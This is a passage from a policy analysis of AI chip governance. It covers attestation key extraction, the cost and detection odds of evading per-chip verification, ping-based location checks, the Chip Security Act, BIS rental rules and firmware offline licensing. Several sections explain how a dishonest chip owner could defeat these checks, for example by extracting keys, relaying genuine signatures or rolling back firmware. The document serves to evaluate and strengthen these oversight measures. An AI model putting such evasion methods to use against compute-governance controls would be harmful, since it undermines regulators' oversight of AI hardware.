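For Trainium, a stolen Intel attestation key wouldn't be enough to forge an attestation document, because the Nitro Hypervisor signs the document. In a customer's building, an interposer could still capture the Nitro signing key if that key ever passes through the host's memory modules.

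### One chip's key or a whole class's

The value of an extracted key depends first on how many chips share it. TEE.fail describes an attack on Secret, a blockchain network for confidential contracts that gave the same master key to every machine that validates its transactions. Chuang and colleagues obtained the key by attacking one machine and could then break the confidentiality of the entire network.

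SEV-SNP avoids this by giving each processor its own attestation key. But AMD also lets cloud companies load customised signing keys in place of the processor's own. If a company put the same key on thousands of servers, one successful attack would compromise them all.

Unique keys aren't enough unless the verifier tracks individual chips. If a regulator accepts reports from any genuine chip of an approved model, an owner who has extracted one chip's key can use it to fake reports from any number of imaginary chips. With a register of individual chips, the owner could use that key only to fake reports from the chip it came from, and two simultaneous reports from that chip would look suspicious. Some blockchain projects have responded to TEE.fail similarly, by accepting only processors known to be in secure buildings. Intel likewise suggests that platform owners show which machines they control.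 These measures help tenants choose a host they trust, but they are less useful when the building's owner is the suspect.

Some secrets affect a whole class of chips even when each chip has its own key. Anyone who stole the vendor's firmware-signing key could write firmware that every chip of that type accepts. Any copies Huawei kept of its Ascend chips' root keys would be a similar risk.

Sharing keys also makes it harder to recover from a compromise. A regulator can remove a single compromised chip from its register if each chip has its own key. But if 200,000 chips share a compromised key, the regulator has to either accept forged reports or reject all of those chips, including the ones that belong to honest owners.

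### A worked estimate for 10,000 chips

Supporters of governance functions can concede most of this and still argue that a breakable function is good enough if it makes large-scale evasion expensive and detectable. Training a large model takes thousands of chips, so an owner who has to attack each one might find it cheaper to comply.

Take an owner with 10,000 accelerators at $30,000 each, or $300 million in total. The cost of an attack is roughly

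cost = F + n × (c + q × V)

where F is the cost of developing the attack, n is the number of chips the owner must attack, c is the cost of the work on each, q is the chance of ruining a chip and V is its price. If every chip has its own key and the regulator keeps a register, n is 10,000. With one shared key, n is 1.

The table compares three kinds of attack and leaves out F. The bench attack takes three hours of labour at $100 an hour and ruins 1% of the chips. Those three hours include 45 minutes for key extraction, which is how long it took with WireTap, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. The laboratory attack opens the package, costs $20,000 per chip and ruins 10%. The software attack costs $10 per chip and ruins none. All of these inputs are assumptions except the 45 minutes, and nobody has shown that a key can be extracted from an accelerator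 as easily as from an Intel CPU.

| Attack | Cost per chip attacked | 10,000 separate keys | Share of the chips' price | One shared key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | $10 | $100,000 | 0.03% | $10 |
| Bench | $600 | $6 million | 2% | $600 |
| Laboratory | $23,000 | $230 million | 77% | $23,000 |

On cost alone, the argument works only for the laboratory attack with separate keys. A cost of two per cent of the purchase price wouldn't deter an owner who badly wanted to break a rule. Separate keys also do little against a software attack, because the owner can run it on every machine automatically. Shen and Qin's attack on Milan suggests this risk is real, since it needs no hardware work and Milan's keys are unique to each processor.

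Development costs narrow the relative gap in attack cost between the two key designs. If the development cost F is $5 million, the bench attack costs $11 million with separate keys and about $5 million with a shared one. The relative gap widens again if the fleet is bigger or somebody publishes the method.

Detection does more for the argument. If each attack on a chip has an independent chance p of coming to the regulator's attention, the chance that at least one does is

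P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the chance p that an attack on one chip is noticed is one in a thousand, an owner who attacks all 10,000 chips is almost certain to be noticed. The owner's overall chance of being noticed falls to 63% if p is one in ten thousand, and to 10% if p is one in a hundred thousand. If the chips share a key, the owner only has to attack one chip, perhaps bought second-hand in another country, and the chance of being noticed is p.

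The value of p is hard to estimate. KU Leuven says that Battering RAM leaves no trace, and a server going offline for three hours looks like ordinary maintenance. The people involved may be a better source of evidence than the hardware. The bench attack would take 30,000 hours, which is most of a year's work for 20 technicians, and any one of them could reveal it. That risk is serious for a commercial cloud company but much smaller for a military laboratory, whose technicians have clearances. The software attack might need only two or three people in either case.

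To hide a training run on 1,000 chips, the owner could also attack only those chips and leave the other 9,000 reporting accurately. The bench attack would then cost $600,000, and at one in a thousand the chance of detection would fall to 63%.

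## Proving which chip it is and where it is

A regulator's register of individual chips could record each chip's identity, the company responsible for it, and its location. A chip can prove its identity even if nobody knows which company is responsible for it or where it is.

Device identity means an outsider can tell one particular chip from every other chip of the same model. The chip proves its identity by signing with its own key, as it would for an attestation. This proof doesn't require a list of approved firmware, although malicious firmware might misuse the key.

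Ownership registration links that identity to a company. It is mostly paperwork backed by legal penalties, because a chip cannot detect who owns it.

Location verification means checking a chip's reported location by cryptographic or similarly secure means, so that the verifier knows nobody has faked it.

Suppose a distributor in Malaysia sells 500 AMD Instinct GPUs. Each GPU could prove that it is genuine even if the distributor kept no record of the buyer. If the buyer registers the GPUs and then ships them to China, the register will have the right keys and company but the wrong country. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how a chip might pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before reaching the user, with each sale a chance to divert it.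 It cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

Even a verified location doesn't show who is using the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which might run cloud services for an American company or belong to a training cluster whose operator has ties to China.

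### Timing a signed reply

The best-developed way to verify a location relies on the limited speed of signals. A landmark, which is a trusted server at a known place, sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number and returns it, and the landmark measures how long this takes. The chip can't prepare its answer in advance because nobody can predict the number.

The round-trip time sets a limit on the distance:

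d ≤ v(RTT − t)/2

Here, d is the distance between the landmark and the chip, v is the signal speed, RTT is the round-trip time and t is the minimum time the chip needs to process the message. The division by two accounts for the signal travelling both ways.

Light travels about 200,000 km per second in optical fibre. If a landmark receives a chip's reply 10 milliseconds (ms) after sending a request, and processing takes no time, the chip is within 200,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,000 km of the landmark. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 ms to answer a landmark in Singapore over fibre and could not have sent the 10 ms reply.

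The real distance is usually much shorter than the limit, because cables don't run straight and network equipment adds delay. Each landmark gives a circle, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap. Border areas need landmarks close by. Taipei, for example, is only about 250 km from Fuzhou on the Chinese mainland, a round trip of 2.5 ms.

The choice of v also needs care, because radio signals travel through air at nearly 300,000 km per second, and a chip on a private microwave link could be farther away than the fibre limit allows. A limit that holds for any link would use this higher speed, and the 10 ms reply would then only place the chip within 1,500 km. A lower speed that matches typical internet traffic would draw a smaller circle and give a better estimate for ordinary chips, but an owner with an unusually direct line could then make a chip look nearer than it is.

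### Slow signatures

If the chip takes 50 ms to sign the number, the reply arrives after 60 ms instead of 10. A verifier that hasn't allowed for this will calculate a limit of 6,000 km instead of 1,000 km, and a circle of that radius around Singapore includes Beijing. This is a practical problem because small security chips can easily take tens of milliseconds to produce a signature.

The simplest remedy is to subtract the signing time, but the verifier can safely subtract only the shortest time the chip could take to sign. If the verifier subtracts 50 ms and better firmware could sign in 10 ms, an owner gains 40 ms, enough to put the chip 4,000 km farther away without being detected.

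It is better to keep the signature out of the timed step. The chip and the landmark first agree on a temporary secret key, and the chip signs this exchange to prove its identity. The landmark then sends the random number, and the chip returns a short keyed hash of it, which suitable hardware can compute in well under a millisecond. A timing uncertainty of 0.1 ms adds only 10 km to the uncertainty in distance. The temporary key has to stay inside the chip, because an owner who could read it could give it to a computer beside the landmark, which would answer in the chip's place.

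Landmarks can also repeat the test and keep the fastest reply. Congestion only ever adds delay, so the fastest reply gives the tightest limit.

### Farther but not nearer

An owner can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply. Making it look nearer is much harder, because the chip can't answer a number it hasn't received. If the verifier has chosen v and t correctly, the owner can do this only by separating the key from the chip, for instance by extracting the key and leaving a copy near the landmark. If the key is in the server rather than the accelerator, the owner can leave the server in place and ship the accelerator elsewhere, without any laboratory work.

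A fast reply proves that the chip's key is nearby, but a slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is in China, since a busy network or an uncooperative owner could also cause the delay. A regulator therefore has to require proof that each chip is inside a permitted area, and follow up when that proof is missing.

Some of the chips that fail will be where they are supposed to be. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, a feasibility exercise on LessWrong, identifies frequent false positives as a potential problem. If 1% of correctly located chips fail a given check, a fleet of 100,000 such chips produces 1,000 false alarms each time. Retries help these chips but not distant ones, which can't respond within the time limit on any attempt. If failures were independent, five attempts would remove nearly all of the false alarms, but a bad network route can last for hours, so it would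 make sense to spread the attempts over a day or two.

A smuggler can also disconnect the chip from the internet. The regulator then learns that a registered chip has stopped responding, which is a useful lead but doesn't reveal where the chip went.

### From a 2024 proposal to a product

Brass and Aarne proposed this kind of check for AI chips in 2024. In IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, they compared several methods and found delay-based schemes the most promising. They thought regulators could use the results of these checks to find missing chips and decide where to send investigators.

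Cost is a weak objection to location verification. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, IAPS estimates that a scheme would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Even the higher figure is about the price of 420 accelerators at $30,000 each. One IAPS estimate is that the work could take as little as six months.

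CSET's researchers later compared delay-based checks, which they call ping-based, with in-person, postal and video inspections, inventory tools, satellite positioning and methods that infer a location from network connections. They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Tavenner reports that only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. Satellite positioning did not, for example, because an owner can feed false signals to the receiver. The researchers also simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. The result is strong within the model, but it depends on assumptions about how smugglers would respond, and the researchers themselves warn of serious limitations.

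There is less evidence from real chips. The CAIS Action Fund says working prototypes exist on Nvidia's H100, and Transformer also mentions a demonstration on that chip. These show that an accelerator already on sale can take part in such a check, but demonstrations by people who want them to succeed are weak evidence of how accurate the check would be across a large fleet or how well it would resist cheating.

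*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, proposes recognising each GPU by a hardware fingerprint, because somebody could extract a chip's key. In small-scale tests, the method re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy. If it worked on a large scale, copying a key would no longer be enough to impersonate a chip. But a fingerprint that separates a small number of GPUs may not separate 100,000, and somebody would have to record every chip's fingerprint before the chip could go missing.

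Nvidia has gone further than the other vendors. Its Fleet Intelligence service became generally available in May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). An open-source program on each server collects data about the GPUs and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Fleet Intelligence supports Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs but uses cryptographic attestation only on the last two. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) adds that Fleet Intelligence uses communication delays to assess location.

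On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out accelerators) outside the United States must use the free Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs and Nvidia also plans physical inspections, but the company has not disclosed the penalties for refusing. It also hasn't said exactly how it will verify locations during government audits.

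That last detail determines how well the tool would work against a dishonest owner, who controls the server's operating system and could alter what an ordinary program reports. A signature from the GPU over a timed challenge would be much harder to fake. But if the GPU signs only its identity and configuration, and the server's software supplies the timing, the owner could relay a genuine signature from a GPU in another country.

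Nvidia's public support for tracking is recent. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the proposed legal requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Nvidia's requirement for neoclouds is better evidence that it considers tracking feasible, because it wouldn't require customers to use a tool it thought couldn't work.

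A comparable service from AMD is undocumented. AMD's Device Provenance Service, which covers only a device's manufacture, does not measure where the chip is.

### What the other vendors would need

Transformer reports that James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, found in Nvidia's documentation that its processors already contain the key needed for location checks. The other vendors' position is more mixed. The table covers timed location checks but omits landmarks, which every vendor would need.

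| Vendor | Suitable key | What would answer | Speed of reply | What else is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | In Titan, from Trillium onwards; perhaps also on the chip in Ironwood | The server's Titan, or possibly the TPU | Undocumented | Access to Google's registry of keys; firmware for timed replies |
| AWS | In the Nitro System | The server | Undocumented | A documented identity for each Trainium chip |
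| AMD | Claimed for MI350 and MI400 GPUs | The GPU or its board | Undocumented | Public certificates; firmware for timed replies |
| Huawei | In the 910A, according to its researchers | The Ascend chip | Undocumented | Huawei's certificates and signed firmware |
| Cerebras, Groq | Undocumented | Undocumented | Undocumented | A documented key, before anything else |

AMD is the closest to having a location check tied to the accelerator itself. The MI455X supports a protocol in which the GPU signs a challenge from outside, so the simplest check might need only AMD's certificates, a program on the server and a landmark, which is a machine at a known location that times the reply. But the GPU would have to reply quickly enough. If it takes 50 ms to sign and AMD can't say how much faster it could be, the check might distinguish Europe from East Asia but not Singapore from Shenzhen. New firmware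 with a separate timed step could fix this if the chip's security processor controls that step directly.

AWS's attestation document could probably include a landmark's random number, because the instance can already add its own data to the document. A fast reply would show that a Nitro server is near the landmark, but not that a particular Trainium chip is still in that server. Google's Titan has the same weakness. The on-chip root of trust that TechRadar reports for Ironwood could fix this, but Google hasn't said whether that root of trust can respond to requests from outside the company.

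Proving a chip's identity and location may not matter very much while it is in Google's or AWS's own data centres. Those buildings are few, large and at known addresses, so inspectors could visit them. Both companies also have servers around the world that could be landmarks for checking location, although a landmark is hardly independent if it belongs to the company under investigation. A chip's identity matters more once the chip moves to a building owned by someone else.

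The main obstacle for Huawei's 910A is again that only Huawei can sign new firmware for it. For Cerebras and Groq, the only options supported by public information are visiting the building or checking the surrounding server. A missing Cerebras system would at least be easy to notice, because each one contains a whole wafer.

### The Chip Security Act

The United States may soon require something like this for exported chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*. Supporters then attached it to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last senator whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December 2026 to keep it in the final package. Eastland's sources said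 the measure had changed little. Congress had not yet passed the package, but it has passed a version of this bill every year for half a century.

The most recent detailed wording comes from Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which the Republican congressman offered in June, so the final text may differ a little. Within a year of the law's enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that somebody exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism must enable "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted to destinations of concern". Commerce could choose among several types:

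- Periodic audits or inventories at the approved site.
- Periodic statements from an American company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that all of its chips are accounted for.
- "Ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server", with secure software or firmware to carry it out.
- Other mechanisms that show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

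The bill's "attestations" are statements from a company rather than from a chip, so an exporter could comply without any chip proving its location.

Earlier versions were stricter. The 2025 bill required location verification within 180 days, according to BillTrack50. An August 2025 version, published by the House Rules Committee (2025), allowed a year and required a mechanism "that permits location verification". The committee's version of March 2026 called for reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable". By June, that wording had become "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" that Commerce would make to Congress.

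Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects to the word "periodic", because a company that knows when inspectors are coming can move things before they arrive. This is a fair criticism, but Commerce could require unannounced visits. Rehman also thinks the deadlines are too long, but they are upper limits, so Commerce could move faster.

Huizenga's text also states that nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require a location mechanism that "requires physical changes to hardware", or one that hinders the chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a set area.) This is weaker than forbidding such requirements. If Cerebras or Groq systems turn out to have no suitable key, the likely substitute would be inspections or company statements.

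The bill would go further on ownership by letting Commerce record the location and current user of each exported chip and require designers, distributors and others to supply the information. This would give the register a legal basis, though serial numbers might be enough to compile it.

### TPUs and Trainium, exported or rented

Huizenga's definition of a covered chip is based on export classification and doesn't name a manufacturer. It includes data-centre accelerators in the controlled categories and "functionally equivalent or substantially similar items", but not ordinary CPUs or network switches. Current TPUs and Trainium chips almost certainly have enough computing power to qualify. The definition also makes no exception for companies that ship chips to themselves, so TPUs that Google sent to its own data centre in Singapore would be covered.

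But Google and AWS could comply easily. An American company could sign the periodic statements if it certified "continuous and sufficiently secure control" of its chips and of their operation, repair and disposal. A TPU 8tx in a foreign customer's building is a harder case. Google could probably sign the statements if it ran the machine remotely and handled repairs. If the customer ran the machine alone, Commerce would have to trust the customer's own statements or require inspections or pings.

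Renting out a chip's computing power, however, doesn't require moving the chip. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) previously advised that providing computing power as a service fell outside its export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Since 19 November 2026, a new rule has required a supplier to have a licence to send covered chips to a data centre that it knows will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. That threshold equals the full power of about 750 Nvidia H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

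The rule can also apply to chips that are already installed. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign data centre must get permission before it starts renting that much capacity to such a company. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American companies are exempt there if they meet reporting requirements, which are monthly according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

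| Where the chip is | Chip Security Act, June 2026 text | BIS rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TPU or Trainium in an American data centre | No requirement | Appears not to apply |
| TPU or Trainium in Google's or AWS's own data centre abroad | Covered; company statements could be enough | Licence needed above the threshold for restricted customers |
| TPU 8tx or Instinct in a foreign customer's own data centre | Covered; inspections or pings are more likely | The same, plus a licence to ship to the five countries unless the customer is American |

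Neither measure gives the United States a practical way to make Huawei's chips respond to location checks from a landmark. Huizenga's text lets Commerce waive the requirements if foreign chips that don't meet them put American companies at too great a disadvantage, but Commerce must first try its other export powers and notify Congress.

A location check would do little to enforce the rental rule. A Trainium chip in Singapore would return the same fast, correctly signed reply whether AWS had rented it to a local bank or to a Chinese AI company. BIS relies on the data centre's records of its customers and their owners. If a data centre won't provide enough information, the supplier has to resolve that warning sign before it ships the chips.

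## Licences that a chip must hold to keep running

Under a licensing scheme, a chip stops working or slows down unless it holds a current licence signed by an outside party. The owner of a smuggled chip would therefore have to go back to a regulator every few weeks. A location check alone does not stop a chip that fails it from working, but passing one could be a condition for renewing the licence.

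Secure boot checks only that a chip's firmware is approved, so the chip will run that firmware for anybody, for as long as the chip lasts. A licensed chip stops running the same firmware when its licence expires. Commercial feature unlocking is closer to licensing, because the vendor sells a chip with some part switched off and sends a code to unlock it when the buyer pays. But the rest of the chip works without the code, and the buyer normally doesn't have to renew it.

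Unlike a licence, a remote off switch lets the chip run until somebody sends it a command to stop, so a smuggler can defeat the switch by keeping the chip offline. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* points out that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place. It therefore recommends a "deadman's switch", which stops the chip when no new permission arrives. This is a licence, despite the paper's title. People often call both licences and remote off switches "kill switches", but *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) distinguishes them in a comparison of eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four of the proposals include kill switches, three include firmware-based licensing, and only one includes both.

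### From request to renewal

The usual name for the idea is offline licensing, because the chip needs no internet connection and somebody can carry the licence to it. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, sets out the simplest version he could devise for existing chips. In the variant that asks least of the hardware, it works like this:

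1. The chip completes secure boot and starts the licensing firmware. This firmware contains the regulator's public key, so an owner can't substitute another key without breaking the manufacturer's signature.
2. The chip reads its device ID, which the owner can see but not change, and generates a random number. The owner forwards both to the regulator as a request.
3. The regulator decides whether this owner may use this chip. If so, it signs a small file that contains the device ID, the random number and an allowance of clock cycles (the ticks that pace a chip's work).
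4. The chip checks the signature, the ID and the number. If they are all correct, it sets a meter to the allowance and starts computing.
5. The meter counts down with every clock cycle. At zero the licence has expired, and the chip halts and makes a new request.

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which is just under six days at 2 GHz. He chose cycles because every AI chip can count them and the count roughly tracks hours of use.

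Petrie's main variant uses numbered licences instead of fresh requests. The chip accepts a licence only if its number is higher than the last one used, and it permanently records the new number before starting work. The owner can load several licences in advance and restart the chip without asking anyone. But the record needs storage that the owner can't rewrite. Signing the record isn't enough, because the owner could copy the storage before using a licence, then restore the copy to reuse the licence.

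In both variants the chip checks licences with a public key rather than a secret one, so the key-extraction attacks on server CPUs would not let an owner forge a licence. To keep the chip running without a new licence, the owner would have to stop the meter, make the chip skip the check or disable the halt. Petrie suggests comparing several meters and cancelling the remaining allowance if they disagree. He offers fewer defences for the halt itself, whose security depends on how each vendor builds it.

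### A licence for 720 hours on 1,000 chips

Suppose a regulator licenses each of a data centre's 1,000 chips for 720 hours, or 30 days of continuous use. At 2 GHz, that is about 5.2 × 10¹⁵ cycles per chip.

When the power fails after 300 hours, each chip loses its remaining 420 hours because the meter was in ordinary memory. The total loss is 420,000 chip-hours. Petrie accepts this loss because keeping the balance through a power cut would require memory that the chip can rewrite but the owner can't. When the power returns, chips that use fresh requests stay idle until the regulator answers. An automatic system might approve them almost at once, but not if the regulator's server is also down. Chips with numbered licences can restart with a spare licence.

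Shorter licences would reduce the loss but use up the permanent record faster. Petrie proposes keeping the record in spare fuse bits, of which a chip may have only tens or hundreds. If a chip has 100 and uses one per licence, 24-hour licences would use them all in 100 days. Monthly licences would need 61 bits over five years and leave 39 for restarts, fewer than eight a year. Chips with more storage could avoid this trade-off. For newly designed chips, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* allots 2,000 bits to five years of daily licences.

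If the owner misses a renewal, all 1,000 chips reach zero at about the same time and halt, and a training run has to resume later from its last saved copy. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also considers a severe slowdown instead of a shutdown, which would give an honest owner more time to fix the problem. A large training run usually needs its chips to work in step, so one missing licence could hold up the other 999 chips.

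The regulator can also withhold licences from particular chips. If inspectors find that 50 chips are missing, it can leave those 50 IDs out of the next batch, and the chips will stop after at most 720 more hours of use. Three spare licences on each chip would raise that maximum to 2,880 hours. Petrie proposes limiting stockpiling by requiring an attestation that the old licences are used up before the regulator issues more.

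An owner could try to avoid the licence check by reinstalling older firmware that lacks it. Rollback protection blocks this only if someone has raised the minimum permitted version, so Petrie wants the chip to attest to that minimum as well as to its current firmware version.

Some owners may never install the licensing firmware, so Petrie would require the update by law, or make it a condition of the warranty or of easy approval for future chip purchases. A bug in the licence check that let a chip run without a licence would be as serious as a missing update, because refusing to renew the licence would not stop the chip.

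### What the vendors' hardware would have to supply

Petrie checked only Nvidia's H100. He inferred from its product brief that the chip has the essential features, since rollback protection already needs protected permanent storage, but he couldn't tell how much of that storage was free. He thought a proof of concept might take three months and a more robust version six.

The table compares his requirements with the other vendors' parts. Where an entry is marked "Open", the answer may well be in the vendors' hardware manuals, and the feature isn't necessarily missing.

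| Requirement | AMD Instinct | Google TPU | AWS Trainium | Huawei Ascend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware | Claimed from the MI350 | Titan checks the machine's boot firmware | Nitro checks the server's firmware; open for the chip | Yes on the 910A, according to its researchers |
| Block on older firmware | Open | Titan blocks versions that Google revokes; open for the TPU | Open | Not firm in the 910A prototype |
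| Device ID that the owner can't change | Claimed, perhaps one per board | In Titan; open for the TPU | In Nitro; open for the chip | Root key in the 910A's fuses |
| Protected storage for used licences | Open | Probably some in Titan | Open | Open |
| Firmware that can slow or stop work | Plausible, through the power controller | Open for the TPU | Nitro can keep a server from starting; open for the chip | Yes on the 910A, through the task scheduler |

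Storage is the easiest of these problems to work around, because a chip that makes fresh requests does not need a permanent record. There is no similar substitute for blocking older firmware or for having a way to stop the work.

Huawei's researchers have come closest to demonstrating the stopping mechanism. Their GuardAIn firmware already stops a 910A from running a job whose task list doesn't match an approved one, and a licence check could be added at the same point. On an AMD GPU, the security processor loads signed firmware for the power controller. The design suggests that the controller would be a natural place to slow the chip down, but AMD has not described such a use. Titan and Nitro could prevent a server from starting, but an owner could try the accelerator in another machine unless it has its own check. Cerebras and Groq have no publicly documented root of trust on which to build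 a licence.

Locks that vendors have already shipped would be better evidence than a design. Nvidia restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its GPUs in 2021, which shows that a vendor can slow a GPU down against its owner's wishes, but not that an accelerator can check a renewable licence. Petrie thinks a licence would probably be simpler than the mining limit because the chip wouldn't have to recognise the type of work.

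AMD's MI308, a downgraded MI300X designed to meet American export rules for China, is weaker evidence (BNN Bloomberg, *AMD chief says company ready to pay 15 per cent tax*, 2025). If AMD limits the chip through firmware, some of the controls that licensing needs exist, but if it permanently disables parts of the chip at the factory, the MI308 is little evidence about licensing.

Many chips can also shut themselves down when they overheat, Sharma explains in *'Kill switch'*, a newspaper column from November 2026. The circuit that stops the chip may therefore already exist, but a licence would need signed firmware that can trigger it. Sharma knows of no widely documented case in which Nvidia, AMD or Intel has admitted disabling deployed chips over an export violation.

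### Rented chips and chips in someone else's building

Google and AWS can cut off a customer who rents TPUs or Trainium without using chip-level licences. The customer reaches the chips only through the company's control plane, which can stop the customer's virtual machines and refuse to start new ones. A regulator with legal power over the company could order this today. Chip-level licences would help only if the regulator distrusted the company itself, because Google, for example, won't cut off its own access to TPUs.

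A vendor can lose remote control of a machine in a customer's building. If a ministry that hosted Trainium servers unplugged the network cable, AWS could no longer send a command to stop, but a licence on the chip would still end the work when its meter reached zero. The same applies to a TPU 8tx on a customer's premises. A licence would add even more control over Instinct GPUs, because AMD has no account to suspend after a sale.

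Inspectors can do some of what licences do. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if every chip is in a monitored building, an operator can cut the power to all of them from one point. Licensing would then mainly reduce how often inspectors have to be there. It matters more for chips that have left the approved building, though an owner able to attack the hardware might still get them working. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that chips disable themselves when a licence expires. It claims only that such firmware would reduce the number of working smuggled chips and supplement export controls.

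### Nvidia, China and the word "backdoor"

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. According to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), the agency cited American experts as saying that Nvidia had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely. The agency also mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking and asked Nvidia for an explanation and documents. CSIS notes that Nvidia strongly denied having any backdoors. The summons shows that proposals for built-in controls can cause trouble for a seller before anyone has adopted them, though it isn't evidence that the H20 had a backdoor.

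Nvidia responded publicly on 5 August in a post by its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Takes Firm Stance Against Kill Switches & Backdoors in AI Chips*. The post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, argues that a built-in control creates a single point of failure, and compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. Nvidia accepts features such as remote phone wiping because they are optional and the user controls them.

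Nvidia's argument works best against a secret switch that an outsider can trigger. The rules and code of a licensing scheme could be public, and the buyer would know about the scheme before paying. It would still be a restriction that the owner can't remove, which Nvidia also opposes. But Nvidia has not always kept to that principle, since its own mining limit restricted what owners could do with their GPUs.

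A general search of news and the web found no comparable statement from AMD. CSIS describes AMD, Nvidia and Intel as "publicly cautious" about the Chip Security Act, neither openly opposing nor endorsing it. It is unclear whether Google or Huawei has taken a public position on kill switches.

### Outages, attackers, abuse and lost sales

An honest owner's chips could stop working because of someone else's mistake. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup when the network fails. Longer licences make outages less likely, but they also let a banned owner keep using its chips for longer. The worst accident would be losing every copy of the signing key, which would permanently disable the chips that depend on it. The paper therefore recommends keeping backups in several places. This loss would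 be easier to recover from with Petrie's firmware version, because the manufacturer could sign an update containing a new regulator key, whereas the later design fixes the key in the silicon.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that attackers could use a security mechanism to disable chips, including those in American and allied infrastructure. Offline licensing reduces this danger because the chip doesn't respond to a stop command. Someone who stole the licensing key could mainly keep chips running, which would defeat the licensing scheme without damaging the chips.

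Numbered licences are vulnerable if the signing key is stolen. The thief could sign a licence with the highest possible number, and a chip that accepted it would reject every genuine licence afterwards. The thief would still have to get that licence onto the chip, and the firmware could refuse large jumps in the number. Requiring several regulators to sign each licence, as Petrie suggests, would make the theft harder.

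Requiring several signatures would also protect owners from a single government that withheld licences in an unrelated trade dispute, but not if every signature is necessary, because any one signatory could then stop the chips. Petrie mentions a two-thirds rule, which avoids that problem but doesn't help a buyer who distrusts all the signatories. Petrie would also keep the decision away from chip makers, who might approve questionable customers to avoid bad publicity.

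The commercial objection is the hardest to answer. SIA (2026), the American chip industry's association, says that rushing unproven features into law could undermine global trust in American chips. CSIS compares the problem to the F-35 fighter, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying, partly over American control through embedded software. Petrie replies that licensing might let vendors sell to customers that export rules would otherwise exclude. That is plausible for a cloud company in a country where smuggling is common, but much less so for China, whose government objected to the H20 on suspicion alone that it could be shut down remotely.

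US law will not soon settle whether chips must hold a licence to keep running. The 2025 Senate bill would have had officials study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which the Center for Cybersecurity Policy describes as effectively a kill switch. In the June 2026 text, Huizenga leaves room to study methods of preventing "unauthorized use" and asks what it would cost to defeat them at scale, but the text doesn't direct the Commerce Department to require a kill switch. Eastland reports that the version heading into the defence bill involves location tracking or inventory monitoring, neither of which would stop a chip from running.

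## Reporting how much a chip has computed and what it ran

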